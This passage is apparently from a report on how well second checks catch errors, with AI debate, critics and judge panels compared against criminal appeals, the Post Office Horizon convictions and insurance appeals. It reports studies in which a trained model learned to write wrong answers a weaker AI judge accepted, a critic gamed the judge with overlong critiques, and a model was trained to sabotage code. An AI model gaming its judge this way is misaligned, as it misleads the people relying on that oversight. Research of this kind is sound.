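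Wen and colleagues also tried an automated detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it did even worse, performing little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. The same detector was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. A company that tested it only on planted faults would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on the RLHF-trained model.

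Both models were much smaller than current ones, and reviewers with more time might do better. Later experiments have used stronger models and tested whether debate protects the judge from being misled.

### Debate and the judge's error rate

The evidence on debate was mixed in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that Khan and colleagues found gains when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Experiments led by Zachary Kenton, also in 2024, found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. Some of debate's apparent benefit therefore came from giving the judge missing evidence.

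Newer experiments with people are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the single adviser argued against what they already believed.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports results from October 2026 for 507 people. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, which kept initial accuracy low. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading a single AI's argument for one answer made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

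Adding human judges did not help much more. Across two of the four groups that read a debate, single judges were right 61.3% of the time. Majority votes among them were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Majority votes among three judges with unrelated errors would have been right about 67% of the time, but the voting results come from only 72 groups, so the shortfall could be chance. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before judges talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards.

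Judges' confidence was only partly useful for identifying doubtful verdicts. About a quarter of the judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of those judges were right. An organisation that escalated only the less confident verdicts would never re-examine the wrong 25% of these confident verdicts.

#### AI judges under training pressure

When the judge is an AI model, researchers can track how its errors increase as another model is trained on its judgments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only for measurement and gave them to neither model.

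In ordinary training on AI feedback, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Setting the reward by averaging eight votes from the same judge on each solution didn't prevent this. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

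The critic could exploit the judge too. When the researchers set no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case. They had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left too little room for a clear explanation.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge verifies its claims. Three of the five pairs of models they tested met both conditions, and in those pairs the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge verified solutions much less often after a critique. A primed check can reduce a human checker's effort in a similar way. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

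All these critics speak before the verdict, so none of them can catch the misses that remain.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Whether a second AI model can catch those misses depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied the same problem with human programmers. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, working from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

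In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed on the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas the product rule predicts 115. Programs from different tools and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

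The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two parts of the specification require. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority output. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The share with no failures rose from 56% for single programs to 68% for groups.

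Much of the fall in the mean comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged 173 failures. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, a single program has a 38% chance of containing the mistake, and a group of three has a 31% chance of containing it in at least two members, which is enough for the wrong answer to win the vote.

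The programs would be more useful as checks on one another. If one program contains the shared mistake, the probability that another picked at random also contains it is 17/47, or 36%. An average program fails on only 0.04% of all inputs, so the second program is about 900 times as likely as usual to fail where the first has made this mistake. In the other 64% of cases, however, the two outputs differ and somebody can investigate. The check works only if somebody does, because a majority vote can overrule the program that was right.

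### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

Developers also use panels of AI models to judge other models' output, usually by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had already answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

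The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 judges with unrelated errors. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On average, a model was wrong on 32% of questions, but with this correlation a second model would be wrong on about 59% of the questions the first got wrong.

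Some of those errors are debatable. Of the 51 questions that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of questions on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had given the same answer as the panel. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was also about 2 on a separate test where models chose the better of two responses and each question had a fixed answer.

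#### The comparison with people

Kohli reports that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, roughly twice as many as the AI models. Kohli simulated this panel by drawing ten labels for each question from the 100 that people had given. A simulated reviewer is in effect a different random person on each question, so the figures can't represent two colleagues with the same training or handbook.

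A larger problem is that the same 100 labels determine the correct answer. If most people misread a question, their misreading becomes the correct answer, and any model that read it properly is marked wrong. The data therefore can't show mistakes that most people share, which are the kind a second human reviewer would also miss. This probably makes people look more independent than they are. Comparing ten labels with nine models matters much less, since nine people with the same correlations would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 votes.

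#### A higher number from weaker judges

A panel with a higher effective number can still be worse. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt, to choose the better of two responses. These ten judges had an effective number of 3.51 votes, but each was right only about 63% of the time. Three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an effective number of 1.41 votes, but each was right at least 91% of the time and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The effective number measures how much a panel's members add to one another, and the three leading models made few errors for one another to correct.

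The two studies used different models and tasks, so the gap between 2.18 and 3.51 does not mean that AI judges became more independent during 2026. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from the same company.

For a second check, it is more useful to know how many of the first judge's errors the second would dispute. In a comparison on 400 pairs of responses, six leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.44. The five small models were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. If the models within each group are treated as alike, these averages give roughly the following results for 1,000 decisions by a leading model:

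| Second judge | Disputes among the first judge's 110 errors | Disputes among its 890 correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 55 | 55 |
| A small model | 62 | 292 |

The small model's errors overlap less with the first judge's, and it catches slightly more of the first judge's misses despite being much less accurate. But the seven extra catches come with 237 extra false alarms. A manager who chose the second judge by error correlation alone would pick the small model, which is the worse choice under most plausible weightings of misses against false alarms.

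### Which models share mistakes

Two studies from 2025 looked for patterns across many models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a statistic called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Observed agreement is the average probability, across all questions, that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. CAPA adjusts for chance because two accurate models often agree simply by being right. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and put all their probability on one option per question. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3% (0.2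 × 0.2 ÷ 3), totaling 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, where zero would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The models were openly available and the questions were all multiple-choice, so the trend may differ for long written answers.

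They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. It also extended to similar models from other developers, so buying the judge from a different company does not guarantee that it will be free of this bias.

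*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which was how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models agreed more on wrong answers if they had the same developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they shared neither.

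Some overlaps in models' errors are hard to predict from public information. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It indicates what share of these joint errors an organisation could find by comparing the two answers. At 60% agreement, the comparison would expose 40% of joint errors, and the matching answers in the other 60% would look like confirmation. The measure doesn't give the chance that a second model is wrong when the first is.

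### How much diversity helps

An Amazon project gives good evidence for using a diverse panel. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to check 12,726 algorithm-generated labels for product listings, for example by judging whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They ran seven models with three different prompts each. These 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but no single judge did better than the majority vote. With three judges, accuracy was 91.8% using three different models and 89.9% using one model with three prompts.

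The project's data can also be used to estimate how many of the algorithm's errors the panel missed. The panel disputed 1,416 labels, and experts found 946 of them wrong. It accepted the other 11,310. An expert audited 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. After weighting for how the researchers chose the sample, this implies about 268 errors among all the accepted labels. The panel therefore missed about 22% of the algorithm's errors, with a plausible range of 12% to 31%. Scarinci and colleagues report that the panel corrected 83% of errors, but they count only errors among the labels it disputed.

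Unanimous judgments were more reliable in some tasks than in others. The expert overturned none of the 100 audited labels on which all 21 judges had agreed, but unanimous panels in Kohli's experiment were wrong 9% of the time. Whether a listing mentions a colour is usually clear from the text, while whether one sentence implies another can depend on how people read the sentences.

Kohli's best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better on every test. But without a set of correct answers, an organisation can't tell which judge is best and may pick a bad one. A panel protects against that, just as voting among programs overrode the one that failed 10,469 times.

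Adding many judges is harder to defend. In Kohli's data, five judges were worth 1.96 votes, and the other four added only 0.22. The evidence gives little reason to expect much from a ninth or twenty-first judge. It supports adding one or two accurate checkers that are built differently, then investigating when they disagree.

### The catch rate on a human reviewer's misses

Kohli, Hossain and colleagues, and Scarinci and colleagues tested panels whose members judge the same cases together, rather than checks on cases that a person has already approved.

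Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, come close to this measurement, but with an AI model as the first reviewer. They tested three inexpensive language models and two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose among fixed answers without explaining their choices. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated to Jev's. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

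These results come from the first reviewer's most confident errors, so they don't apply to all its misses. Human ratings also defined the correct answers, and most of the AI judges marked written work lower than the raters did, so some of the joint errors may reflect a stricter standard. Still, confident errors are the ones that don't get escalated. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed only the uncertain verdicts to a language model, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

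The closest result for human reviewers comes from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained AI critics to find faults in code, then ran them on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The critics identified hundreds of errors, although most of the tasks didn't involve code. This shows that an AI model can catch some errors that people have approved, but the catch rate is unknown because nobody knows how many errors the data contained. The critics also reported some bugs that didn't exist.

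Two studies of labelling provide weaker evidence. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compares AI models' ratings of summaries with those of paid online workers, using experts as the reference. When the two disagreed, the models were more often closer to the experts. But this doesn't show what share of the workers' mistakes the models would catch. If the workers approved 100 bad summaries and the models objected to 30 of them, the models would be right in all 30 disputes but would still have missed the other 70.

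In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), people and AI models marked faulty or manipulative passages in texts. The researchers checked the models' marks by hand. The marks they judged correct overlapped with the human marks by only 24% on a strict count and 51% on a looser one, so the models evidently found some problems that people had missed. However, the human marks varied in quality, and more careful reviewers might have missed fewer problems.

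The table lists the results relevant to a second check. Some of the percentages count all of the first reviewer's errors, including good cases it wrongly rejected, so they are only a rough guide to how often the second reviewer misses what the first one missed.

| Study | First reviewer or source | Second check | Share of the first one's errors that the second doesn't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | AI-written program | Another AI-written program | About 36% for the main shared mistake |
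| Kohli | AI judge | Another AI judge | About 59% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Leading AI judge | Another leading AI judge | About 50% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Labelling algorithm | Panel of 21 AI judges | About 22% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Decision model, most confident errors only | Language model | 86.5% to 96.0% |
| McAleese and colleagues | Human rater | AI critic | Unknown, though it caught hundreds |

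Only the last row has a person as the first reviewer, and it is the only row without a percentage. None of these experiments measures how often a second check catches a human reviewer's misses. An organisation needs that figure before it can decide whether to add a check by an AI model or a second person after a human sign-off.

Estimating a second reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points requires about 100 known misses by the first reviewer. In ordinary use, if 1% of outputs are bad and the first reviewer misses 20% of those, researchers would have to examine about 50,000 outputs to find 100 misses. An experiment in which half the outputs are wrong and first reviewers approve 60% of the wrong ones would need only about 330 outputs.

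Wen and colleagues' programming task already provides what is hardest to obtain for this experiment, programs that a person approved but a more thorough set of tests shows to be wrong. Researchers could mix these with correct programs and give them to a second student and to a different AI model, without revealing the first student's verdict. They could compare how many of the first student's misses each one caught and how many correct programs each one rejected.

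## What appeals catch and miss in courts and health insurance

American criminal cases include known misses that researchers didn't have to plant. Since 1989, DNA tests have cleared convicted people, often after appeal judges had upheld their convictions. In these cases, the conviction is the sign-off, the wrongful conviction is the miss, and the appeal is the later check. Health insurers publish appeal figures for millions of decisions, but nobody has established which of those decisions were wrong.

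### The first 200 people cleared by DNA tests

*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examines the cases of the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. Almost all had been convicted of rape, murder or both. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79% of the 200. Forensic evidence, mainly blood typing and microscopic hair comparison, helped to convict 57%. Informants testified against 18%, and 16% had falsely confessed.

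Ronnie Bullock challenged his wrongful conviction four times in court and lost each time. In 1984 an Illinois court convicted him of raping a nine-year-old girl, after she and the young victim of a similar attack picked him out of line-ups. An appeal court rejected his argument that the identification procedure had been suggestive. Two further petitions to state courts failed, and in 1991 a federal judge dismissed another on procedural grounds. A DNA test cleared him in 1994, after he had spent eleven and a half years in prison.

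Courts gave written reasons for their rulings in 133 of the 200 cases. Before the DNA tests, they had reversed the convictions of 18 of those 133 people, or 14%. Garrett counted a reversal only if the court ordered a new trial and no higher court overruled it.

To have something to compare that rate with, Garrett matched each of the 121 people who had not been on death row with someone convicted of the same crime in the same state, whose case had a reported decision in the same year. He chose the matches before checking whether a court had reversed their convictions. None of the matched cases involved a DNA test.

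| Group | People | Convictions reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by DNA, all with written decisions | 133 | 18 | 14% |
| Cleared by DNA, death sentence | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| Cleared by DNA, other sentence | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| Matched cases, other sentence | 121 | 12 | 10% |

Appeal courts reversed the convictions of innocent people no more often than those of a matched group convicted of similar crimes. Nobody knows how many of the matched group were also innocent, but if most were guilty, the appeals did not single out the innocent. The groups are small, so the true reversal rate could be six or seven percentage points higher for the innocent group than for the matched group. Even then, courts would have left more than four-fifths of the innocent group's convictions in place.

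### Why the innocent looked guilty on appeal

Appeal judges mostly worked from the trial record, which contained the mistaken witness's testimony and the unreliable hair comparison but usually no evidence that exposed either problem. They also knew the verdict before they started reading. Even when the judges read carefully, this kind of review fails the own-evidence test.

The legal rules then required the judges to defer to the jury. Sixty of the 133 argued that the trial evidence was too weak to convict them. For such a claim, the court views the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and asks whether any rational juror could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Testimony from a sincere witness who identifies the wrong man easily meets that standard. Only one of the 60 won a lasting reversal on this ground.

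Courts could also find a legal mistake but uphold the conviction under the *harmless error* rule, which applies if the prosecution shows beyond a reasonable doubt that the mistake did not contribute to the verdict. For 21 of the 133, a court agreed that a complaint had merit but called the error harmless. The rule works badly when the remaining evidence is false, because each mistake looks more harmless as the amount of other false evidence grows. If two witnesses have wrongly identified the same man, for example, a faulty laboratory report seems to make little difference.

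Judges called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" for 10% of the innocent group and 8% of the matched group, so they were about as confident when the prisoner was innocent as in comparable cases. Their doubts did sometimes lead to a reversal, and 11 of the 18 reversals rested on complaints about unreliable trial evidence, such as bite-mark testimony or a statement from a hypnotised victim.

Few prisoners could offer new evidence. Before their DNA tests, 16 asked for a new trial under state rules on newly discovered evidence, and none succeeded. DNA testing gave prisoners new evidence that didn't depend on what a witness remembered or what a jury believed. But new evidence helps only if the reviewer gives it enough weight. In Larry Holdren's case, an early DNA test contradicted an expert's trial testimony that hairs from the crime matched his, but a federal appeal court called the discrepancy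 "at most harmless error".

The innocent prisoners presumably knew they were innocent, and Shavell's models rely on this kind of private knowledge. It didn't help the courts at the first stage, because everyone in both groups appealed. At later stages, the innocent group persisted about twice as often. Among people without death sentences, 31% of the innocent group went on to a second round in the state courts, compared with 15% of the matched group, and 17% petitioned a federal court, compared with 9%. Persistence might therefore signal error, but prisoners who keep fighting are also more likely to obtain the DNA test that puts them in the innocent group, which could explain some or all of the difference.

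### The people whom appeals freed

The 14% figure doesn't measure the share of innocent prisoners whom appeals free, because people who go free after winning an appeal don't need a DNA test and so never enter the sample. Of the 18 people whose convictions courts reversed, 12 were retried, and juries convicted all of them again. DNA cleared the other six before their retrials. An acquittal at retrial would have kept a person out of the sample, so the sample could hardly have included any other retrial result.

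A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose courts wrongly convict 1,000 people and appeals free 300 of them for good. Courts also reverse 63 of the other 700 convictions, but juries convict those 63 people again. Appeals have reversed 363 of the 1,000 convictions, or 36%, but a researcher who later studies people cleared by DNA can draw them only from the 700, and would find a reversal rate of 9%.

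The matched group has no such filter, because it can include people who went free after a reversal. A fair comparison might therefore show that appeals do favour the innocent. For the same reason, the 86% figure for people in Garrett's group who never won a lasting reversal is not a conditional miss rate. DNA also helps only where the criminal left biological traces, which is common in rape but not in forgery.

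The evidence about how judges reasoned is stronger than the comparison of rates. In at least 115 cases, courts reviewed an innocent person's conviction, let it stand, and explained why in written decisions.

### Three reviews of a death sentence

Death sentences receive far more scrutiny, and later reviews kept finding serious faults that earlier ones had let through. *A Broken System* (Liebman, Fagan and West, 2000) studied American death sentences from 1973 to 1995. A state's highest court usually hears the first appeal. State courts may then consider a second challenge, called post-conviction review, and finally a federal court can review the case through *habeas corpus*.

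| Stage | Sentences that reach it, per 100 | Reversed for serious error | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State appeal | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| State post-conviction review | 59 | At least 6 | At least 10% |
| Federal habeas corpus | 53 | 21 | 40% |
| Sentences that survive all three | 32 at most | – | – |

The federal courts reversed about as large a share of cases as the first appeal courts did. If every court looked for the same faults in the same material, that share should fall at each stage, because the earlier courts would already have removed the most obvious errors. In a newspaper-style opinion piece, Liebman and colleagues asked what a fourth check would find.

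One reason is that later courts considered material the first appeal court didn't have. Of the second-stage reversals, 37% resulted from extremely poor work by defence lawyers, typically a failure to look for important evidence. Another 16% resulted from prosecutors suppressing evidence that favoured the defendant. A judge who reads only the trial record can't notice a witness nobody called. The federal judges also had more organisational independence, because they were appointed, while nearly all the state judges had to face voters.

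A federal reversal shows only that two courts disagreed, and the federal court may have applied a stricter standard. The table's path for 100 sentences is also approximate, because the rates come from different sets of cases. By 1995, state high courts had finished reviewing 4,578 sentences, but federal courts had finished only 599. In *Another Recount* (2001), Latzer and Cauthen criticised the findings after comparing them with their own research on 110 years of capital appeals.

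#### Legal error and innocence

A court that throws out a death sentence hasn't necessarily concluded that the prisoner is innocent. It may have found that the jury never heard about the defendant's mental illness, which could affect the sentence without casting any doubt on who committed the murder. Liebman and colleagues traced what happened after 301 reversals at the state post-conviction stage:

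| Outcome after the reversal | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty of the capital crime | 22 | 7% |
| Guilty, or no retrial, with a result short of death | 225 | 75% |
| Death sentence again | 54 | 18% |

The 68% overall reversal rate therefore measures serious legal error, and the share of prisoners who are innocent is likely to be much smaller. But 7% isn't a reliable estimate of that share. Juries sometimes acquit guilty people for lack of evidence, and the 12 people in Garrett's sample who were convicted again at retrial were innocent.

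All this review is slow. Among cases that reached the federal stage and ended in execution, an average of nine years passed between sentence and execution. When a court found an error, it could still prevent the execution, but it could not restore the years the prisoner had already spent under sentence.

### The Post Office's computer records

In Britain, hundreds of criminal cases depended on one faulty computer system. Sub-postmasters, who run local post office branches, had to use Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office introduced in 2000. The Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024).

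Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. Suppose a bug raised that figure by £5,000. An auditor would count the cash correctly and report £5,000 missing. An investigator, a prosecutor and a jury could each then miss the mistake, because they would all be comparing the cash with the same wrong figure. Adding more reviewers who relied on Horizon would not have prevented this shared failure.

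English courts also presumed that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Fujitsu had such evidence in its internal logs of known errors, and the Post Office had a contractual right to obtain them. But when the Court of Appeal later examined 42 of the prosecutions, it knew of none in which the defendant had received those logs.

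An appeal soon after the trial would have faced the same records and the same presumption. Many people didn't appeal, and some had pleaded guilty. In July 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of a group who had applied many years after their trials. Another former defendant, Mrs O'Donnell, didn't appeal at the time and died in 2016. Her widower brought an appeal on her behalf, which the Court of Appeal heard in 2023.

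#### Convictions that seemed to prove the system reliable

The mistakes also made later ones harder to catch. In a 2010 report, a Post Office manager cited the record of successful prosecutions as evidence that the sub-postmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. The manager also warned that an independent review would have to be disclosed in court and would raise questions about past convictions. The Post Office didn't appoint independent reviewers until 2012.

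A company can make the same mistake with AI by treating its reviewers' approval of a million outputs as evidence that the model is safe. Those approvals are very weak evidence if nobody has checked whether they were right.

The UK government blames the wrongful Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, so they involved more than an innocent blind spot that everyone shared. The sub-postmasters had known from the start that the figures looked wrong, but they lacked the error logs that would have allowed a court to believe them.

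#### How the convictions came undone

The new evidence came out through a different kind of case, a lawsuit that about 580 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office. A High Court judge heard technical experts and studied internal documents, and in 2019 he found that faults in Horizon had created a material risk of false shortfalls. It also emerged that Fujitsu could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

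The Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that can send old convictions back to the appeal courts, referred 42 cases. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions because the prosecutions had depended on Horizon and there was no independent evidence of an actual loss. It upheld the other three, in which Horizon's reliability was not essential to the case.

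Reviewing each case separately was slow. Harjinder Butoy received a sentence of three years and three months in September 2008. He applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission in December 2019, and the court quashed his conviction in April 2021, more than twelve years after the trial, according to the commission's *Butoy, Harjinder*. Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage* reports that courts had quashed fewer than 100 of the convictions when Parliament took up the matter in 2024.

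Parliament then quashed remaining convictions as a group through the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*. This cleared people without an application, including those who had died, lost hope or never heard of the commission. But the Act leaves out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, including those where it dismissed an appeal or refused permission to bring one. That exclusion makes sense for the three convictions the court upheld in 2021 with full knowledge of the faults, but it would make much less sense for anyone who lost an appeal before the faults came to light.

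The law also covered only Horizon. Horizon's predecessor, a program called Capture, had faults in the 1990s too. By May 2026 the commission had referred three Capture cases to the Court of Appeal, including a conviction from 1998 (Robinson, 2026, *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office bid to delay Capture scandal case*).

### Health insurers that reverse most of the denials people appeal

In American health insurance, few people appeal, but most appeals succeed. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers require *prior authorisation* for many services, meaning a doctor must ask the insurer's permission before treating the patient.

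Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those, or about 380,000, which is about 9% of all denials.

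Because the people who appeal aren't a random sample, we can't conclude that 80.7% of all denials were wrong. If every reversal corrected an error and every denial that survived an appeal was right, the share of wrong denials could range from 9% if all the unappealed denials were right to 98% if they were all wrong. The share could even be below 9%, because KFF points out that some first requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, and the insurer may have decided those correctly on what it had.

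The reversal rate is also a poor way to compare insurers. Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests and are wrong about 200 of them. Insurer A makes appeals difficult, while Insurer B makes them easy. Both correct every wrong denial that somebody appeals.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong denials | 80 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 16 of 800 | 480 of 800 |
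| Share of appeals that succeed | 83% | 27% |
| Share of wrong denials corrected | 40% | 90% |

Insurer A has three times the reversal rate but corrects fewer than half as many errors. The reversal rates alone would not justify a journalist in concluding that A wrongly denies more treatment, or A in claiming that its appeals work.

Actual appeal rates vary even more than in this example. In 2024, people appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and 19.9% of denials by CVS Health. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of the appealed denials it reconsidered, while Centene, another insurer, overturned 95.5%. These differences could come from the quality of the first decisions, how hard it is to appeal, or how often doctors forget to attach records.

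#### Why 67% in 2025 is not a fall from 80.7%

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace.

The 67% for 2025 is not comparable with the 80.7% for 2024. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests at six large insurers, which together have 69% of Medicare Advantage members, while the 2024 figure covers insurers of all sizes and includes urgent requests. For 2025, insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership.

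Weighting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One receives 900 appeals and decides 90% of them for the patient, while the other receives 100 and decides 40% for the patient. Counting every appeal equally gives an overall rate of 85%, but weighting by membership gives 65%. Kaiser, which receives few appeals and reversed its denial in only 40% of them in 2025, lowers an average weighted by membership but hardly affects one weighted by appeals.

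The differences between the three kinds of insurance in 2025 may partly reflect incentives. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, whereas the other two kinds of plan have no automatic outside review. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review prompts Medicare Advantage insurers to look harder at the first appeal. That fits Shavell's argument that the prospect of review can improve an earlier decision, although the plans also differ in their patients and the services they cover.

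### Errors that leave no one to appeal

All these insurance appeals correct denials. As with social security benefits, nobody appeals a wrongful approval. The doctor gets the fee, and the patient may not know that the scan or operation was unnecessary. In oversight terms, a wrongful denial is a false alarm and a wrongful approval is a miss, so appeals do not catch insurers' misses.

Insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024. If 2% of those approvals were wrong, about 970,000 wrong approvals would be missing from the appeal figures, more than twice the number of appeals that year. Auditors could estimate the true error rate by reviewing a random sample of approvals. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 5,000 would usually give an estimate within about 0.4 percentage points of it, provided the auditors could recognise unnecessary treatment.

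Criminal courts have the same gap when the error favors the defendant. A guilty defendant won't appeal an acquittal, and American prosecutors generally can't. The victim may be certain the verdict was wrong but has no right to appeal it. Lawmakers accept this to protect people from repeated prosecution, but it means reversal rates contain no information about wrongful acquittals.

Most AI sign-offs resemble the insurer's approvals more than the court's convictions, because the people at risk usually don't know about them.

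### Where each system loses its errors

An appeal corrects a mistake only if someone files it, the reviewer has evidence that can expose the mistake, and the reviewer acts on that evidence. Appeals in courts and health insurance fail at different steps, so they need different remedies.

Suppose each system makes 100 errors. In the first, all 100 people appeal, but only ten have new evidence, and the reviewers accept it in eight cases. In the second, all 100 have evidence that would persuade a reviewer 80% of the time, but only ten appeal, and eight win. Both systems correct 8% of their errors. Doubling the number of appeals would help only the second system, since everyone in the first already appeals. The first would correct more errors if more people had new evidence.

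More appeals on the same trial record would probably have freed few of Garrett's prisoners. More appeals would probably help Medicare Advantage patients more. If another 11.5% of denials were appealed and only half of those appeals succeeded, insurers would overturn about 15% of all denials instead of 9%. Insurers could review that many more denials without waiting for patients to appeal, by sending a random sample to a fresh reviewer.

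People harmed by an error may know about it and still be unable to prove it. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases knew about the error, but the Post Office controlled access to the evidence. Many of the prisoners in Garrett's study had similar trouble even after DNA testing became available, because police or prosecutors refused to hand over the samples. A right to appeal is therefore much more useful when it comes with a right to inspect the underlying records.

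Those records also have to survive until someone can use them. Larry Youngblood argued before the United States Supreme Court that police had failed to properly preserve biological evidence from his case, and he lost in 1988. Twelve years later, a test of the degraded samples with better technology cleared him. Retrospective scans of AI transcripts likewise depend on the company keeping the originals as well as the summaries.

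## Who caught the errors that passed approval in deployed AI systems

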